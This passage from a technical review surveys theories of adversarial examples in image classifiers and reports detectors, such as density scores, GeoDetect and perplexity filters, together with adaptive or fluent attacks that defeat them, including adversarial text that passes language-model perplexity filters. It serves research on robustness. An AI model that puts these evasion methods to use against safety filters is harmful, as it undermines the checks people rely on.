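where the z values are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The classifier is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the 500 coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was no higher than about one in 100 billion. At a typical point on the inner sphere the squared coordinates are all small, so the sum is close to the average coefficient and the individual mistakes cancel. An attack looks for a point that lies mostly along the directions with wrong coefficients.

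Training on 50 million points put all 500 coefficients in the right range and removed the adversarial examples. But when Gilmer and colleagues started a model of the same design at a perfect solution and trained it further, errors appeared within 1,000 steps, even though the average loss was falling.

The theorem sets a much looser limit on the distance to errors when data have few intrinsic dimensions. The spheres have 499 intrinsic dimensions in a 500-dimensional space. With 26, the upper end of Pope and colleagues' estimate for CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest error could be as large as about 0.46 times the radius at an error rate of 1%. In the experiments, the attack found no errors in networks trained on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues also described a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of handwritten digits and lay at an average distance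 of 6.59 from the others. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so its error rate alone did not require them to be that close.

Adversarial examples are not inevitable in the concentric-spheres task either. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, so a rule that labels every point longer than 1.15 "outer" is always correct and withstands any change shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that builds a nearly perfect robust classifier for this task from training data, which common methods fail to do.

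### Gal and Smith's reply

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, accept that the spheres experiment refutes the simple low-density hypothesis, but they trace the result to a defect in the network. The label of a point on a sphere doesn't change when the sphere rotates, and the network had no way of knowing this except from examples. They argue that a model that captures all such invariances of the data can have adversarial examples only where density is low. If it can also tell when an input is unfamiliar, it has none at all. The proof has three steps:

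1. The idealised model labels every training point correctly and with certainty. Since it has the right invariances, it does the same for every transformed copy of a training point. On the spheres, one training point from each is enough, because its rotations cover the whole sphere.
2. The model's output varies continuously with the input. Each of these points therefore has a small ball around it in which the model is confident of the same, correct label.
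3. Outside all the balls the model is uncertain, by assumption. Errors there don't count, because Gal and Smith define an adversarial example as an input that the model labels wrongly with high confidence.

Gal and Smith's argument relies on a strong idealisation, a network that ignores exactly those changes to an input that leave its label the same. For photographs, nobody can list all such changes, let alone build that network. The argument also assumes that the model's uncertainty rises steeply enough to be high wherever its labels stop being reliable, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith say they have not proved that such a model exists.

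Researchers tested the idea on artificial digits whose density they could calculate. A generative model produced the digits from two hidden variables, so the manifold was two-dimensional. When they attacked an ordinary network, the images' density fell on average during the attack, as the off-manifold view predicts. They also attacked a close approximation to the idealised model. It averages over many networks that fit the training data, and its confidence drops where they disagree. Adversarial changes of up to 0.1 per pixel fooled it on 14% of images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. For a single ordinary network, the figures were 52% and 3%.

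A two-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional space favors the off-manifold view, since almost every direction leads away from the manifold. The averaging method is also too slow for large networks. A faster approximation, which switches off random parts of one network, left "holes" far from the data where the model was confident about meaningless images.

The reply explains the spheres well, because more data or a better-suited design removed the on-sphere errors. High-dimensional geometry therefore did not make those errors unavoidable. It determines how close errors will be if the network's design and training produce any.

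### Bounds for other kinds of data

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument from spheres to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. All such images together form a cube with sides of length 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within straight-line distance ε of an error, with probability at least

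1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. An even spread over the whole cube would have a density of 1.

Suppose two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, so that U = 2. With ε = 1, the formula gives a probability of at least 99.94%. For an image with 3,072 values, changing every value by about 4.6 steps out of 255 moves the image a distance of 1, and the change is hard to see. If photographs were spread out like this, no classifier could be robust.

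The guarantee disappears for concentrated data such as photographs. If the images of a class used only half the range of each value, U would be at least 2 to the power 3,072. The formula would then guarantee nothing for ε below about 18.4, and a change of that length can alter every value by a third of its full range. For data that lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues answer that one can thicken the manifold by adding a little random noise to every image, and then apply the bound to the noisy images. But the bound then applies to inputs near the manifold instead of the data themselves.

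A classifier can also avoid the bound by outputting "don't know" for most of the cube, as Gal and Smith's idealised model does. An attacker could still move images into the "don't know" region, which would make the classifier less useful but would not produce a confident wrong label.

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this does not reduce the best achievable robustness. If the blocks are b pixels wide, the change needed to fool the best possible classifier is b times as long. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which fits the codimension argument, because enlargement adds directions in which the data do not vary. Adversarially trained networks followed the theoretical scaling. The researchers also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 images,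 which have 3,072, and found CIFAR-10 far more vulnerable even with adversarial training. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which are less concentrated than digits. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

### Errors under random noise

The theorems about spheres and cubes start from the error rate on a known distribution. For real images, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started instead from something they could measure, the error rate on copies of an image with random noise added. They compared it with the case of a flat decision boundary. If noise with standard deviation σ per value causes errors at a rate μ, a flat boundary must lie at distance

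d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

from the clean image. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the clean image, 24 times as far. A classifier can therefore label 99% of the distant noisy copies correctly and still have an error very close by. In many dimensions the random direction of the noise is almost parallel to any given boundary, whereas an attack goes straight towards it.

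Ford and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks came close to matching the formula. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". By the formula, the nearest such error should be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, an attack found an error much closer, at 0.024. Networks with adversarial training also made fewer errors under noise, though one for handwritten digits resisted small chosen changes but did no better with noise. Several published defences that had already failed against better attacks gave no improvement under noise.

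If 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 cause errors, a theorem implies that at least half of all the copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. The formula for the clean image, however, depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

Noisy images lie off the manifold, so these results are compatible with adversarial examples lying there too. But Ford and colleagues' calculation does not use density. It predicts the distance to an error from the error rate alone, and would do so equally well if noisy images were common in the training data. When they trained a network on noisy images (σ = 0.15), it reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise. So errors under noise do not come only from leaving noisy images out of the training set.

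### The linear argument

The flat boundary in Ford and colleagues' comparison is the boundary of a linear classifier, which Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed as a model of what goes wrong in deep networks. A linear classifier computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and chooses between two classes by its sign. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. Adding ε to xᵢ raises the score by εwᵢ if the weight is positive, and subtracting ε raises it by ε|wᵢ| if the weight is negative. The attacker can do the better of the two for every value, so the largest possible shift is

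ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose a linear classifier takes 3,072 input values, its weights all have size 0.05, and an attacker can change each value by up to ε = 8/255. The absolute weights sum to 153.6, so the attacker can shift the score by 4.8. A score of 2.4, which in logistic regression means a 92% probability for the correct class, would fall to −2.4, or 8%. With the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture and weights of the same size, the shift would be 236.

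Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% when every pixel changed by 0.25 in the worst direction. They argued that deep networks behave similarly because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. In their account, the direction of a change matters more than the point it reaches, so the same change should cause errors on many images and in many models. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

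The argument from linearity is incomplete, because a large sum of weights also makes the scores of ordinary images large. An attack works only if it shifts the score by more than the gap between the classes, and that depends on the direction of the weights. Tanay and Griffin built linear classifiers that are not vulnerable in this way, so linearity alone is not enough to cause the vulnerability. Their boundary tilting is one account of why the weights would point in a direction that makes a classifier vulnerable.

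Goodfellow and colleagues' results also fit the off-manifold view in part. A linear score keeps growing with distance, so a linear model is most confident far from the data, where its confidence is least justified. They contrasted this model with a network whose confidence in a class falls with distance from a central example. That network misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. However, training a generative model on the distribution of the digits did not help. The model misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of attacked ones.

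### Non-robust features

The linear argument leaves open why training gives weight to directions that are so easy to exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that those directions carry real information about the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

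- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change to each input.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets only the first condition.

A faint pattern spread over many pixels can be such a feature. Suppose each of a picture's 3,072 values is shifted on average by +0.01 in class +1 and by −0.01 in class −1, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. Nobody could see the difference, but the sum of the values gives the correct class 98.7% of the time. An attacker who changes every value by 4/255 reverses the pattern, and accuracy falls to about 10%.

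To find out whether real images contain features like this, Ilyas and colleagues made small adversarial changes to the CIFAR-10 training images so that an ordinary network assigned each one to another class. They then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. In one version, every image of a class got the same wrong label. The resulting network was right 43.7% of the time, a figure that Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, takes from their results. Guessing would give 10%, and a network that had learned only the visible content would nearly always be wrong.

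In the test, the adversarial change was the only connection between the images and their correct classes, so it must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs and helps to identify them. This is hard to reconcile with Shamir and colleagues' claim that adversarial changes contain nothing resembling the class they lead to.

In another experiment Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in the same way. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they made the adjustments with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on the resulting images had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

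The journal *Distill* published several replies. Nakkiran designed an attack that fools one network while leaving the predictions of ten others correct. It succeeded 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its examples fooled a newly trained network into the chosen class, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. He then repeated the relabelling experiment:

| Attack used to make the training images | Accuracy on the true labels | Agreement with the shifted labels |
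|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing about the true classes from his adversarial examples. It learned to associate the visible content of the pictures with the wrong labels. So some adversarial examples are merely "bugs" of one network.

Nakkiran also produced bugs in a task without non-robust features. The images were all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule for this task withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel. The trained network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its answer.

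In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and the network also did well on the original test set. He regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from errors. If he is right, good accuracy after training on wrong labels does not prove that the altered pixels contain useful features. *Robust Feature Leakage* raises another possibility, that the adversarial changes also slightly altered robust features. Ilyas and colleagues answer that the version of their experiment that relabels images by a fixed rule excludes this explanation, because its robust features point to the wrong class.

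They also say that they never claimed non-robust features cause all adversarial examples, and that Nakkiran's result strengthens their case in one respect. The examples that failed to fool other networks were also the ones that networks learned nothing from, as one would expect if networks share mistakes because they learn the same features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, concludes that the sceptics replicated and largely extended the original findings. That is fair for the accuracy results, but it understates Nakkiran's evidence for a separate cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two causes and calls examples that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

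### Superposition

A more recent account looks inside the network. Here a feature is a concept that the network represents, such as "wheel" or "fur", as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 500 outputs has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. Networks seem to represent many more concepts than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

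aⱼ + sum over the other features i of aᵢ × (overlap of i and j),

where a is the strength with which a feature is active. The second part is interference. It is usually small because a natural image activates few features. But if an attacker slightly activates 100 features, each with a strength of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.1 with "wheel", the network reads an extra 0.5 for "wheel" in a picture without wheels.

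In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The networks represented more features in superposition when the features were active less often. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

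Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in a full-sized image classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's outputs as combinations of a few features. The autoencoders worked better on robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. A many-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, although a one-step attack barely changed it. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that these measures are indirect. They could not change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness, so they cannot say how much it matters for robustness.

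In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derived the best attack on a small linear network from the overlaps between its features. The attacks they found by gradient steps had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted attack (1 is a perfect match, and random directions scored 0). When the narrowest layer was wide enough to give each class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Feature overlap also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on strongly correlated data arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks on one also worked on another. The arrangements varied when the data was uncorrelated, and 5% of attacks transferred.

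In image classifiers, the match between predicted and observed effects depended on how far the researchers narrowed a layer of the network. With ten CIFAR-10 classes in a two-dimensional layer, the correlation for effects on the remaining classes was 0.89, but with ten dimensions it was only 0.16. The two-dimensional layer also reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 59%, so the strongest evidence comes from a network too inaccurate for practical use. Strong regularisation also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79, without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

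### Agreement and conflict with the off-manifold view

The off-manifold view claims that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold and that this is why the classifier gets them wrong. Most rival accounts are compatible with the first claim. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit superposition to usually end up off the manifold, because natural images do not activate features in those combinations. The linear argument does not depend on where adversarial examples lie, but a change that follows the weights will usually leave the manifold because most directions do. Nakkiran describes an ordinary attack as a mixture of an on-manifold part, which carries features, and a random off-manifold part. He designed his own attack to use only the off-manifold part, though he did not measure how far it left the manifold.

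Even changes to non-robust features can produce unlikely inputs. In the example of the faint pattern, suppose the pictures also show a clear shape that people use to classify them. After a change of 4/255 per value, a typical picture has the shape of one class and the pattern of the other. Only about one in 4,000 natural pictures with that shape has a pattern at least that far towards the other class. At the usual limit of 8/255, the share is about one in 600 billion.

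The conflict is mostly about the cause. If low density is responsible, training has left the classifier's response to these inputs largely undetermined, and more examples of the right kind should correct it. If non-robust features are responsible, the classifier has learned from the training data how to respond to the faint pattern, and more data of the same kind would only make that response more precise. On the spheres, more data removed the errors of one design. It would not remove them in the faint-pattern example, because the pattern predicts the label and training only for accuracy does not stop the classifier from using it.

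## Are adversarial examples less likely than ordinary inputs?

Researchers have tested the off-manifold view by measuring the likelihood of adversarial examples. They have used these measurements to support three different claims: adversarial examples are unlikely on average, they are always unlikely, and classifiers get them wrong because they are unlikely. Evidence for the first claim is not by itself evidence for the other two.

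### Likelihood under a model of pixels

In *PixelDefend*, Song and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, on the unaltered CIFAR-10 training images. They then attacked a separate classifier by changing each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and used the PixelCNN to compute the likelihood of the attacked images. The PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

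To judge a single image x′, they ranked its probability among those of the N training images:

p = (1 + number of training images xᵢ with P(xᵢ) ≤ P(x′)) / (N + 1),

where P is the probability under the PixelCNN. An image from the training distribution is equally likely to land at any rank, so the p-values of such images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those of the CIFAR-10 test images almost were. An image less probable than all 50,000 training images would get a p-value of 1/50,001.

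Attacked images had systematically lower likelihoods, and their p-values clustered near zero, but so did the p-values of images with random noise of the same maximum size. The test images averaged 3.0 bits per dimension, and only 175 of the 10,000 exceeded 4.5, compared with 9,874 of their noisy versions. An increase from 3.0 to 4.5 bits per dimension makes a CIFAR-10 image about 10^1387 times less probable. The classifier still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% without noise.

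Any good model would assign low likelihood to the noisy images. The noise at each colour value is a random whole number from −8 to 8, and it takes log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, to record which of the 17 numbers it was. No model can average fewer bits per colour value than that on noisy images, except where values are cut off at 0 or 255. An adversarial change is not random in this way, so its effect on likelihood had to be measured.

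The most damaging images were also not always the easiest to recognise as unlikely. The p-values were especially good at detecting random noise and two gradient attacks that make fairly large changes, but they were less sensitive to two attacks that search for the smallest change that will cause an error. Those two attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6% and 0%, while random noise did little harm.

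Song and colleagues reply that networks tolerate noise because of their design, and that nothing in the data requires it. To show this, they defined a classifier that copies the original network on images below 4.5 bits per dimension and guesses at random above that. They calculated that it would get 90.6% of ordinary test images right but only 11.0% of noisy ones. A classifier can therefore have high test accuracy and still fail on nearly all unlikely images. Their actual network, however, classified most of the unlikely images correctly, and low likelihood does not explain which ones it got wrong.

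### Attacks that stay on the manifold

The accuracy of a likelihood depends on the model that assigns it, so some researchers have measured distance from the manifold instead. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They knew the manifold exactly because they had written the program that made the images. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image the program could have produced with the same letter and font. The search almost always led back to the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the adversarial change, which means the change was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

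They got the same result for handwritten digits, where they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. Both results are good evidence about where ordinary attacks end up, but random noise would have given the same results. With the letter and font fixed, the program has six free settings and an image has 784 pixels, so a random change would have about 99.6% of its length at right angles to the manifold. In the test with 50 neighbours, the figure would be about 97%.

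Stutz and colleagues also give a reason why attacks should leave the manifold at right angles. If a classifier has learned its task well, its loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold near a training image. Moving along the manifold then barely changes the loss, so the loss must rise fastest in a direction that points away from the manifold. They assume that the classifier makes no mistakes on the manifold near that image.

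Stutz and colleagues looked for such mistakes by attacking the settings of the letter program instead of the pixels. An attack could slightly rotate or stretch a letter, for example, and the result would still be a letter the program could make. For real images, they trained a separate generative model for each class, in which ten hidden variables determine the image, and attacked those variables. Both methods found errors, although they describe these errors as significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

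The two kinds of error also responded differently to more training data. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, in step with the falling error rate on test images. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors that a search has found. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, and for one type of network it stayed near 100% however accurate the network became. The off-manifold view predicts this, because more images from the same manifold don't constrain the classifier elsewhere.

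Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, report that on-manifold attacks are more effective than ordinary ones. Their main method also changes the hidden variables of a generative model, which they call the latent space. They ran it against networks with ordinary and adversarial training, and measured the accuracy that remained:

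| Images and training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

On networks with ordinary training, the two attacks are about equally effective, though the latent attack is slightly weaker on digits and ImageNet. The large differences are on networks with adversarial training, which were trained to resist small pixel changes. The latent attack limits how far the hidden variables may move but not how far the pixels may, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that its images are not close to the originals, so there was no reason to expect a defence against small changes to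 stop it. Conversely, a CIFAR-10 network trained on latent attacks kept 26.7% accuracy against them but only 3.2% against pixel attacks.

Their other method does limit the pixel change. They computed the directions in which the training images of each class vary most and least, and confined the attack to some of them. An attack along the 500 directions of greatest variation reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 12%. The figure was 22% for the 500 directions of least variation and about 5% for an unrestricted attack. This counts against the idea that attacks work only in directions in which the data hardly vary. It is weaker evidence about the manifold, because a flat space of 500 dimensions is far larger than a curved manifold with perhaps 26, and most points in that space are not natural images. On-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10 that used the 128 directions of Shamir and colleagues'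 autoencoder were much weaker than unrestricted ones. How strong on-manifold attacks look therefore depends heavily on how the manifold is approximated.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for the weakness of adversarially trained networks, using a simplified problem in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud. Adversarial training makes the classifier overestimate how widely the data vary. Along a direction with true variance λ, the estimate is too large by a factor of

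½ + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/(Lλ) + ¼),

where L is a penalty on the size of the adversarial change. With L = 100, the factor is 1.02 for a variance of 1 and about 110 for a variance of 0.0001. Adversarial training thus prepares the classifier for changes in directions where the data hardly vary, and does almost nothing about the others.

The quality of the generative model limits all the latent attacks. On small photographs of faces, most of Stutz and colleagues' "on-manifold" examples did not look very realistic. When they used one generative model for all classes instead of one for each, some attacked characters turned into a different character, so the classifier's answer was no longer wrong. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to tables that mix numbers with categories. Across six datasets, its attacks produced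 far fewer statistical outliers than ordinary attacks did, but their success also depended critically on how accurately the generative model could rebuild its inputs.

Even so, adversarial examples are not always unlikely. The clearest counterexamples come from the generated letters and from Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres, where the researchers knew the exact manifold. The same is probably true of photographs, but no experiment has had a good enough approximation of their manifold to prove it.

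### Density in a network's own features

If adversarial examples are usually unlikely, a system could refuse to classify inputs of low density. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimated density from the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer, where they expected images of the same class to form simpler clusters than in pixel space. Suppose the classifier assigns image x to class t. Its density score is the average, over all training images xᵢ of class t, of

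exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where φ(x) is the list of outputs for image x and σ sets how quickly the contribution of a training image fades with distance. An image scores high if the network represents it much like many training images of the class it has chosen.

Feinman and colleagues found that between 70% and 99% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, depending on the attack, had a lower density than their originals. The shares were almost the same when they compared attacked images with noisy images whose changes were about equally large, which is the stricter test that the off-manifold view has to pass. However, they measured density in the network's own features. An attack has to shift those features to change the label, while noise that leaves the label alone need not shift them much. Some difference between attacked and noisy images was therefore to be expected, regardless of their densities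 as pictures.

Feinman and colleagues built a detector that combines density with a measure of the network's uncertainty. They measured its AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random harmless image. The AUC was 92.6% on handwritten digits and 85.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50% for guessing.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector and nine others, and defeated all of them with adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, the density detector failed even against an attack not designed to evade it, and the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image in 80% of cases. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density in 92% of cases, but they used a different version of Carlini and Wagner's attack and a different network. The size of the change probably matters too.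 Feinman and colleagues' changes had an average length of 2.70, whereas the attack Carlini and Wagner used needed only about 0.17 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. A change of 0.17 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values is less than one colour level per value.

Density did give some protection on handwritten digits. To keep the density of their adversarial examples normal, Carlini and Wagner had to increase the average change from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people could begin to notice it. However, they warn against generalising from digits. Another detector, which looked for unusual activity in directions where digit images hardly vary, worked only because the pixels around the edge of a digit image are nearly always exactly zero and attacks tended to make them slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, which has no such empty border, the same test found no difference between natural and adversarial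 images. A general statistical test for whether two sets of images come from the same distribution also found none, even with 10,000 images.

A test that finds no difference between two distributions does not prove that they are the same, and the PixelCNN detected attacks that this kind of test might miss. The evidence that adversarial examples are unlikely on average is strong for attacks that ignore likelihood and change pixels by several colour levels. It is mixed for the smallest changes and for density in a network's features. The claim is weak for attackers who aim for high density.

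### Models of pictures and text

Models that match pictures with text give similar results. *GeoDetect* found that attacks push CLIP's representations in directions rare for ordinary pictures, and it uses this to detect attacks. One of its scores is the average distance from a picture's representation to the ten nearest representations in a batch of unaltered pictures. In tests where CLIP matched pictures with captions, *GeoDetect* reports an AUC of at least 99.5% for this score against attacks not designed to evade the detector.

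The study also includes adaptive attacks that try to keep this score low, though with a different batch of reference pictures. These attacks lowered the AUC to between 60% and 74% for CLIP, and to between 50% and 74% for two models that merge pictures and text in a joint representation. A score based on the intrinsic dimension around each picture did better on one collection of captioned pictures, with an AUC of 84% to 95%, but ranged from 32% to 92% on another. The study calls the detector robust and reports that it also withstood a further type of adaptive attack, but many of these figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

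One of the attacks not designed to evade the detector still evaded the distance score. It targeted the joint representation of picture and text, and in one model the score's AUC was 33%, meaning that the attacked pictures were usually closer to their neighbours than unaltered pictures were.

In text, the usual measure is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and

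perplexity = 2 to the power of the average of −log₂ P(token).

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the average number of bits per token, the textual counterpart of bits per dimension. Some attacks on language models use strings optimised without regard to meaning. These tend to read as gibberish and have very high perplexity, so a filter that rejects text above a threshold can catch many of them. Fluent adversarial text has ordinary perplexity and passes the filter. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because the filter then rejects harmless inputs such as computer code, lists of names or text in a language the model knows poorly. Fluent attacks are another counterexample to the claim that adversarial inputs are always unlikely, at least by a language model's estimate.

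### Whether low likelihood causes the errors

Only weak evidence suggests that classifiers get adversarial examples wrong because the examples are unlikely. Random noise makes images very unlikely but causes few errors. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment showed that many adversarial changes contain information about the class, which low density would not explain.

The networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random noise provide more direct evidence. In one version, the noise randomly added or subtracted a fixed amount at each pixel. The one-step attack also adds or subtracts a fixed amount, but it chooses the signs rather than drawing them at random. If the amounts are equal, an attacked digit is one of 2^784 equally probable noisy versions of the original. Yet the network trained on this noise was about as easy to fool as one trained without noise. However, training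 can sample only a tiny fraction of these versions, and those that fool the network may together be very improbable. The result therefore counts against low density as the cause but, like the errors on the concentric spheres, is compatible with the argument from probability mass.

Artificial images with a known distribution could provide a better test. Suppose a clear shape determines the class of every image. The experimenter could then vary two properties of the training data independently:

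- The images either do or do not vary in directions that have nothing to do with the class. If they don't, any change in those directions leaves the manifold. If they vary enough, the same change leads to an image of ordinary density.
- A faint pattern either does or does not help to predict the class.

This gives four training sets. The experimenter would train the same kind of network on each and attack all the networks with the same limit on the size of the change. If low density causes the errors, filling the empty directions should remove most of them, with or without the pattern. If non-robust features cause them, the errors should appear with the pattern and largely disappear without it. Both causes could also contribute. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles resemble the training set with empty directions and no pattern, and networks trained on them became easier to fool as the number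 of empty directions grew. This suggests that empty space can contribute to errors without non-robust features, but their experiment did not include the other three combinations.

The two explanations are much harder to separate for photographs. Adversarial training reduces errors, as either explanation would predict. It puts examples into the empty regions, but the added images also show one class while carrying the faint patterns of another, which teaches the network that those patterns are unreliable.

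## What the likelihood of a generative model measures

*PixelDefend* and engineers who use likelihood to judge whether a test case is plausible both assume that a generative model gives lower likelihoods to inputs unlike its training data. The assumption held for noisy and attacked CIFAR-10 images, but it fails badly for some images unrelated to the training data.

### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalising flow called Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a collection of street photographs of house numbers. They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothes, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. In bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, the averages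 were:

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The model trained on photographs assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to new photographs. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image, so the likelihood of a house number was typically about 10^994 times that of a new photograph.

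A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the same reversal, so it is not specific to flows. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The reversal occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers gives photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, as expected.

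Samples from the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never look like house numbers, although the model assigns house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox.

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a partial explanation. For a simplified version of Glow, they derived an approximate formula for the difference in average log-likelihood between two collections of images with the same average pixel values. Whatever parameters the model has learned, the formula gives a higher likelihood to the collection whose pixels vary less. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but a smaller variance. Fading images towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, raised the likelihood of both collections. The approximation is crude, as they acknowledge, but it correctly predicts the direction of the effect.

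### The typical set

Part of the paradox comes from confusing density with probability. Suppose an "image" consists of 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image's log-density is a constant minus half its squared distance from the centre, so density is highest at the centre, where every value is zero.

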